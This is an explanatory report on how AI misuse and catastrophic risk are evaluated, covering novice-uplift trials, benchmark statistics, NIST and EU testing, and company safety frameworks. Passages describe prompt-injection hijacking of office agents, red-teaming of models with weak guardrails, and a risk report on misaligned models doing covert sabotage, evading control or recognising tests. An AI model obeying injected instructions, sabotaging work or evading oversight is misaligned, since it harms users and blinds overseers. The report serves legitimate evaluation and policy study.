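| Simpler task | Science questions that are much easier than the harmful task | Failure suggests that the model cannot do the harmful task, but success shows little |

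In biology, evaluators can rarely use a task that closely matches the real one, because that would mean helping someone make a weapon. A safe proxy is the next best option, but it may be easier than the real task. If the harmless substance is easier to handle than the dangerous one, a novice's success with it is weaker evidence that they could make the weapon.

A test can relate to the harm in more than one of these ways. The 2025 trial, for example, used safe proxies for several subtasks. Question sets mostly belong in the last two rows, so a high score on one does not prove danger.

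### Ruling a danger out

For several years, developers used easy tests to argue that their models were not dangerous. The argument has three premises:

1. If the model could help someone complete the harmful task, it could also pass the easier test.
2. The evaluators got the model's best performance on the test.
3. The model clearly failed, and not by bad luck.

If all three are true, the model cannot give enough help with the harmful task.

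The first premise depends on experts knowing which task is easier. They usually judge this by what is easy for people, which is not always easy for models. A task may also be easier overall but require a skill that the harmful task does not. For example, a model that cannot read graphs would fail a simple test full of graphs but might still give excellent spoken advice.

The second premise is about elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. In the LabBench tests, one-sentence hints showed that agents often had knowledge they had failed to use. Without trying the hints, an evaluator could have concluded that the agents lacked that knowledge. Evaluators may have only three weeks to find the right prompt, while attackers may have months. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the measured risk and the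 level that would cause concern, partly because attackers may have more time, money and knowledge than the testers.

The appropriate amount of elicitation depends on the actor in the threat profile. A well-funded group might retrain the model and build software around it, but a lone beginner probably wouldn't. Testing with expert prompting shows what the model could contribute, which may be much more than a beginner would get from it.

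The third premise requires repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). If a 10% success rate would be dangerous, ten failures are not enough to rule it out.

A pass does not support the opposite conclusion, because a harmless model may pass too. How much a pass reveals depends on how many harmless models do so. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice through the harmful task, and that a model this capable would pass the easy test 95% of the time. If a share *q* of harmless models also pass, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is:

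(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × *q*)

If only 10% of harmless models pass the test, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is harmful from 10% to 51%, and a failure lowers it to under 1%. If 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the estimate only to 10.5%. Nearly every new model will then pass, so evaluators will usually learn almost nothing from the test.

Until 2025, as METR explains, companies could rule out biological risk by pointing to benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. That year, models outperformed experts on most of these benchmarks, so the results could no longer rule out the risk, though they didn't show that it was real.

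When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger safeguards called the ASL-3 Standard. Its policy required them for any model that reached a capability threshold, and for any model that the company had not yet determined was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic therefore applied the standard to Opus 4. Its earlier models had only the ASL-2 Standard, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds protection against more sophisticated attackers, such as criminals trying to steal the model's weights.

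Anthropic later explained that, because the model had done better on its evaluations, the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but that the company was not claiming to know it was risky.

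The same evidence would have allowed a release with weaker safeguards under a policy that required proof of danger. Anthropic's rule is safer when the harm could be very large, but it also means wrongly blocking some scientific questions. Stronger models will pass the same easy tests, so the company will have to keep the safeguards until someone designs a test hard enough for a harmless model to fail. TIME reported that Anthropic could relax the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

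### A trial with 153 beginners

A much harder test, which included Claude Opus 4, began the month after that release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that represented the work of producing a virus.

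The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

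The table compares the results with two computer-based measurements. One is from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

| Measurement | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core laboratory sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the task where models seemed to help most | 55.3% | 68.8% |
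| Novices' accuracy on screen | About 5% | About 17% |
| Troubleshooting questions | Virologists' own scores | o3, working alone, beat 94% of them |

One might expect from the last row that people with models would do much better in the laboratory. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without.

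The on-screen study found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and more accurate than experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models were still wrong most of the time. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model.) Novices could improve this much and still be hardly more likely to complete a long procedure in which every step has to work.

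The models could still have helped, because only nine people across both groups completed the sequence, too few for a reliable comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When they analyzed the tasks together, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a considerable benefit. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which could matter for an attacker who can keep working beyond the trial's eight weeks.

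One of the two main explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results is that beginners could not get good help out of the models or recognise bad help. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the people who used the models most did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more use alone was not enough. In Zhang's study, models alone often beat novices working with models, which also suggests that people did not use the models as well as they could have.

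The other explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in November 2026. One laboratory task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 participants in the group with models got this step right, because the materials they requested included the correct ones. But many also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part therefore appears to be 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

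The same trial might find more uplift with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. These improvements would not help much if poor manual skill had been the participants' main obstacle.

For lone beginners using models from mid-2025, the trial is better evidence than any benchmark, because it directly measured how much the models helped. It is weaker evidence about experts or about models released since. It also doesn't cover a whole attack, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and let participants work on the tasks separately. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each model in between. METR limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least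 partly reverse, which excludes models that people can download.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single score can also hide how consistent a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four slight variations. Given several tries, the models got almost every question right at least once, but their answers were substantially inconsistent when the researchers repeated a question or varied it slightly. Most of the inconsistency involved basic visual perception, where letting the models think for longer helped little.

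Some inconsistency arises because small error rates compound. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of four unrelated questions correctly has only an 89% chance of getting all four right. Similarly, if someone relies on a model's advice for a 20-step procedure and the advice is right 97% of the time at each step, the chance that it is right at every step is 54%. At 90% per step, the chance is 12%.

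Whether a misuser needs this consistency depends mostly on whether they can recognise a failure and how easily they can try again. An attacker with a practice copy of a system can check each result and keep trying, and even a 1% success rate gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. Someone generating abusive images can likewise discard the failures and try again. For these tasks, evaluators should measure whether the model succeeds at least once in many attempts.

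Consistency matters more in laboratory assistance, because a beginner may not notice a wrong instruction until an experiment fails two weeks later, and may not know which of ten instructions caused the failure. A test should therefore count the tasks on which the model gives correct advice every time. Consistency also matters in a live phone scam, where one strange answer may end the call. For mass phishing, the average success rate is the most useful figure, because the sender doesn't need every email to work and cannot easily improve a bad one after sending it.

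An attacker can sometimes make up for a model's inconsistency by asking the same question five times or comparing the answers of several models. That works if the errors are random, but not if all the models make the same mistake. An evaluator who keeps the results of every attempt can estimate how much this checking would help an attacker.

The easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also show that failing an easy task does not prove that a model could not help with difficult science. Models that do better than most virologists on written questions can fail at visual tasks that are trivial for people. Failing an easier task is evidence that a model would fail a harmful one only if the easier task requires the same skills at a lower level.

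### Tests built from lists of harms

Evaluators can also start from a category of harm, write requests that fall under it, and count how often the model gives a harmful answer. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, does this for twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules for its category, and the tested system's grade depends on how many responses do.

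A test of harmful answers measures a system's propensity to give them, safeguards included, but is a poor measure of its capability. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. One is excellent at chemistry and refuses 999 of them. The other complies with 100 but is so weak at chemistry that its instructions are useless. The first gets a much better score, although it would be far more dangerous if someone found a way around its refusals. A test of laboratory assistance would rank the first as more dangerous.

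The count of harmful answers is more relevant to a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils, since few pupils will try to defeat the safeguards and many might see a cruel or reckless reply. A developer deciding how strong the safeguards need to be has to know what the model can do without them, which is why the participants in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers. Either result becomes misleading when a company reports it under a shared heading, such as "chemical weapons", without specifying which one it measured.

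### NIST's newer guidance on measurement

Since Appendix C, NIST has published more detailed guidance on several of these choices. The draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents, advises evaluators to decide first what they want to find out, then choose a benchmark that can show it. That would rule out choosing a virology quiz because it is available and then describing the score as a measure of how much a model helps in the laboratory. NIST has acknowledged elsewhere that evaluators sometimes generalise results beyond the test setting without justification. It also lists, as an open research question, how to distinguish a model's best or worst performance from its average reliability.

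AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics of evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which estimates performance on a wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 30 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, however often the evaluator repeats the test. But if the 100 questions are a random sample of the troubleshooting problems people might ask about, its accuracy on all such problems could plausibly be between 61% and 79%. The evaluator can narrow that range only by adding new questions, not by repeating the same ones.

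NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models for this purpose. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that:

log odds of a correct answer = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The evaluator treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample from a larger population and estimates both terms from all the results together. This can give a more precise measure of uncertainty and show which questions are unusually hard, but only if the assumptions are reasonable. For example, some questions may be hard for one model for reasons that do not affect others, in which case a single difficulty for each question is too simple. NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they are using so that others can question such assumptions. The method does not help evaluators infer from these results what a model can do in a laboratory, because the larger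 population contains only similar questions.

Published benchmark questions may also end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by remembering the answers. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas on data it does not release (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for errors or judging how closely they resemble real work. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing 112 of their 544 questions and keeping a private set for evaluation.

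Standard tests will not suit every category. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) is for organisations that need to build their own. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), an announcement from the American National Standards Institute. This flexibility is useful for a hospital or a bank with an unusual application, but it may make comparisons harder, since two organisations could follow the same method and end up with different tests.

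NIST's draft SP 2400-801 extends this guidance to uplift, which automated benchmarks cannot measure. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on uplift studies and found difficulties at every stage, from design to interpretation. Some practitioners are developing shared libraries of tasks and keeping fixed versions of the tested systems so that later studies can repeat earlier ones. Otherwise, a company might update its model during a trial. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28, so the results come from a changing mixture of models.

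Finding people willing to work without AI is also becoming harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a trial in which a growing number of software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial will probably underestimate the benefit. The researchers concluded that their new data were unreliable for estimating how much AI was speeding up developers' work.

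METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone a model. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This design is easier to recruit for, and it suits a company that wants to know how much its new model improves on the last one. But its baseline rises with every release, so evaluators would still need an occasional group with no model.

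## What governments and developers test

The table below compares NIST's list of harms with what five organisations set out to test: NIST's own AI centre, the European Commission through its code of practice, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rows are the twelve risks in AI 600-1, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are not on NIST's list. The companies' entries come from their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what it does when it finds one. Anthropic's dates from July 2026 and was still listed as current on its website on 2 December. OpenAI's dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

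"Threshold" means that the framework sets a capability level at which the company must respond. "Required" means that every company following the EU code must assess the risk, and "if identified" means that a company must do so only after finding that its model poses that risk on a systemic scale. "Tested" means testing without a threshold. A dash means that the programme or framework does not call for a test, though someone may still run one.

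| Risk | NIST's AI centre | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Tested (chemical, biological) | Required | Threshold (chemical, biological) | Threshold (chemical, biological) | Threshold |
| Confabulation | — | If identified | — | — | — |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | — | If identified | — | — | — |
| Data privacy | — | If identified | — | — | — |
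| Environmental impacts | — | If identified | — | — | — |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | — | If identified | — | — | — |
| Human-AI configuration | — | If identified | — | — | — |
| Information integrity | Tested in part (Chinese models) | If identified | — | — | — |
| Information security | Tested | Required (hacking) | Tested | Threshold (hacking) | Threshold (hacking) |
| Intellectual property | — | Separate copyright chapter | — | — | — |
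| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | — | If identified | — | — | — |
| Value chain and component integration | — | — | — | — | — |
| Loss of control | — | Required | Threshold | Threshold (in part) | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | — | Required | — | — | Threshold |

All five test for hacking and for help with chemical and biological weapons, and four cover loss of control. The companies differ on harmful manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 and left it to its usage rules, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. No company has a threshold for any of the other ten risks on NIST's list.

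The companies do test for some of those ten. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes how the company tested it. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported on invented facts, hateful and sexual content, and bias. Under OpenAI's framework, a bad result on hacking can hold up a release, but a bad result on bias has no consequence.

Anthropic's entry for information security is unusual because none of the four thresholds in its policy covers cyberattacks. The company still tests its models' hacking skills, and it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of that model's skills. So a company can act on a category that has no threshold, but outsiders can't tell beforehand what result would make it act.

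### The American centre's programme

In an overview from March, NIST (2026) listed four kinds of testing at its AI centre, then still called CAISI:

- automated tests of general capabilities, in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics
- national security tests, which look for dual-use capabilities in hacking, chemistry and biology
- rapid evaluations of new frontier models from China
- tests of how well AI agents withstand attacks.

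Two of these have little to do with any list of harms. The centre's focus areas include tracking competition with China and helping American AI spread through the economy, and mathematics scores are useful for both. Anyone who inferred the centre's programme from AI 600-1 alone would get most of it wrong.

The centre's most original work is on agents. An agent that reads a user's email can obey an instruction hidden in a message, such as an order to forward the user's files to a stranger. The centre built a copy of an office suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models, and measured how often attackers could hijack an agent working there. It has since built a system that generates attacks by evolutionary search, keeping and varying the ones that work best, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST reports that ordinary security benchmarks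 often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

To test for misuse, the centre needs models that will not refuse harmful requests. Its agreements with developers, which are all voluntary, give it access before and after release and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. In May 2026 the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that those companies agreed to hand over models with few or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

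The centre also chairs an interagency group called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Its other members are the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The group gives NIST, a measurement agency with few experts on weapons programmes, access to the many who work at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Its results go to "key partners" in the government's national security community. TRAINS had not disclosed its benchmarks by May, so outsiders could not check which chemical or biological tasks it used.

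The table has only a half-entry for information integrity because of a political decision. The AI Action Plan told NIST to drop misinformation from its risk framework, but it also asked for published evaluations of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The centre has published such an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Government testing therefore still covers information integrity in foreign models, but it covers confident falsehoods from American models only when they bear on security.

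Other parts of NIST cover some of what the centre leaves out. Its Information Technology Laboratory runs evaluations of generated text, images, video and deepfakes, and a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which helps organisations evaluate their own systems. A separate project was due to release a first set of deepfake challenges for forensic examiners in September 2026. These are all measurement tools, and none of them gives anyone a reason to delay releasing a model.

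It is unclear how much the centre will tell the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that administration officials told the centre in June to pause public reports of its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. The centre has since published assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the pause has either ended or never covered Chinese models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

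### What one published evaluation measured

In May, the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an example of its public testing (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so anyone could download and alter it. The centre tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table compares the results with those of two American models.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
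|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 63% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% |
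| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% |

The cyber benchmark has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and the centre estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of them. PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

To combine the results, the centre estimated each model's ability with the same kind of equation as in AI 800-3, giving the five domains equal weight. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 therefore means about twelve times the odds, so it should succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 was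 about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own tests had put the model level with systems only about two months old. The centre's estimate differs by six months because it used different benchmarks, which can happen even when a government and a developer share a list of categories. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but fell well behind it on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had reported no results. The centre's figure is more credible than the company's because the centre committed to its set of tests beforehand, and two of them used questions that a developer was unlikely to have trained on.

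The evaluation provides little evidence about harm. Only one benchmark tests hacking, and it carries a fifth of the weight. The two science benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and the published results include no test of chemical or biological misuse, even though the model's weights are public. The centre may have run such tests and sent the results only to other agencies. An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security weaknesses and censorship as well as performance and cost.

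### The federal framework that stayed secret

EO 14409, the executive order on AI innovation and security behind the June pause, created a second American testing scheme, separate from the centre's agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies build classified benchmarks of advanced hacking ability. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define publicly. The government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

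The White House finalised the framework in August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that it did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

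The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of the pages. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still not public by early November.

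There are good reasons to keep a benchmark classified. A list of the exact systems a model must break into would help attackers, and developers could train their models on the questions. These reasons apply much less to the categories, because the government could say whether the framework tests for biological weapons without revealing any questions.

The Federation makes a narrower objection, that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. This would keep the benchmarks secret while letting the centres examine them.

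### Four risks that every EU assessment must cover

The EU code works in the open and covers more. A company that follows its safety chapter must always assess four risks, whatever its model looks like:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear**: the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging, for example by lowering the expertise an attacker needs.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
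- **Cyber offence**: the model enables large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each one, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It has to do this before putting the model on the market.

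The company must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix to the code gives examples, many of which are also in AI 600-1: discrimination, privacy, sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, environmental damage, and hateful or false content. The appendix also includes public mental health and the concentration of power, which have no heading in NIST's list. This is why many entries in the table read "if identified".

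Whether those entries lead to any tests depends on the company. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU and can spread at scale. A company that concludes its new model is no more biased than last year's could reasonably decide that bias is not specific to advanced capabilities, write down its reasons and run no test. A regulator who disagreed would have to challenge that reasoning, because the code does not name bias among the four.

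Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that ignores the code can still comply by other means, but it has to show the Commission that those means are adequate. A company that has done nothing about one of the four named risks would find that hard.

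### How state laws define a catastrophe

Two American states steer testing through definitions of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

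1. given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions treat weapons and hacking differently. A model meets the weapons condition if it helps a person, so the fitting test is an uplift trial. The hacking condition applies only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so evaluators need to test whether it can complete an attack alone. A model that doubles a human gang's productivity but never acts autonomously falls outside the definition. So does a wave of 60,000 frauds that cost their victims $20,000 each, because the $1.2 billion loss does not come from a single incident.

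California also sets its own baseline. Its definition excludes information that a model gives if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's model, to show that the information was already available.

New York's legislature set different thresholds when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through a model's own conduct. The model's conduct counted only if it happened without meaningful human intervention and would be a serious crime if a person did it. An accident that killed 70 people would have counted in California but not in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer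 to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither state specifies which tests a company must run. But a company that has to publish how it assesses catastrophic risk will naturally start with tests that match the statutory definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy and deals with that definition in separate compliance documents.

### How a category becomes a threshold

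A category such as "biological weapons" commits a company to nothing. To turn it into a threshold, the company has to say how capable a model must be, in whose hands, and what follows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows the steps. These are its four thresholds, shortened:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them | Keep up its ASL-3 protections or better |
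| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and the level of risk |
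| Automated research and development | Replace or dramatically accelerate top teams of researchers | Much stronger security, monitoring of all internal AI development, and outside review |

The two weapons thresholds differ in both actor and weapon, so they resemble NIST's threat profiles. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023, so it doesn't rise with each release. The misalignment threshold also depends on affordances. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, so the same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a toy.

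The research threshold is the most precisely defined, but no benchmark can show whether a model meets it. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Progress has doubled in speed when one year brings the gains of two normal years. If a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, for a ninefold gain, then a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Evaluators can confirm a doubling only by observing the industry for some time, and by then the model that caused it will have been in use for months.

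Under its earlier policy, Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In November, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported, based on an account by the research-administration body CASRAI, that the wording in Anthropic's filing to sell shares had changed from "may imminently meet" this threshold to "has met" it (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). If this is correct, Anthropic must now get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model that meets the threshold and has significant redactions.

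Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. The policy defines capability thresholds in words, but the company states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. This weakens a main advantage of such thresholds, which is that a company commits itself before it knows the result. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision.

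Developers mostly use three methods, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes from least to most effort in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores lower throughout, testing can stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help with the step that experts think keeps attackers from succeeding, for example by coaching a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of the attack in harmless form, with and without the model. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners was close to a threat simulation. A weak model needs only the first method, so testing takes more effort as models become more capable.

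### Two risk assessments from 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a capability threshold in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

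On 18 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It confirmed this on 1 September, after more evaluations, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days after the confirmation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

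So reaching the highest threshold in the framework, "Critical", led to more safeguards and a release. The framework allows this, so a "Critical" rating does not mean that the company will withhold a model. The safety of the release then depends on how well the safeguards work, which the capability tests did not measure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

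For a risk that no single score can settle, the assessment looks more like a legal argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, does much the same work as the risk sections of a system card, but covers several models at once. Anthropic arranges it by threat model, and the part on misalignment in high-stakes settings runs to more than sixty pages. It covers chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called "Model 2", and builds its case from eight claims:

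1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is expected to do little harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did lead towards catastrophe, safeguards would probably stop it.
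6. For the unnoticed, pervasive kind, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop it.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The first claim is about capability, or what the models can do unseen. The next three are largely about propensity, or what the models tend to do, and the fifth and sixth are about affordance, in this case monitoring and restrictions.

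The argument depends most on the third claim, because Anthropic has least confidence in its safeguards against that kind of misalignment. Four pieces of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each suggests that the danger is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to show that it is very unlikely. This reasoning is sound if the four can fail separately. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would undermine both the behavioural tests and the evidence about covert capabilities at once.

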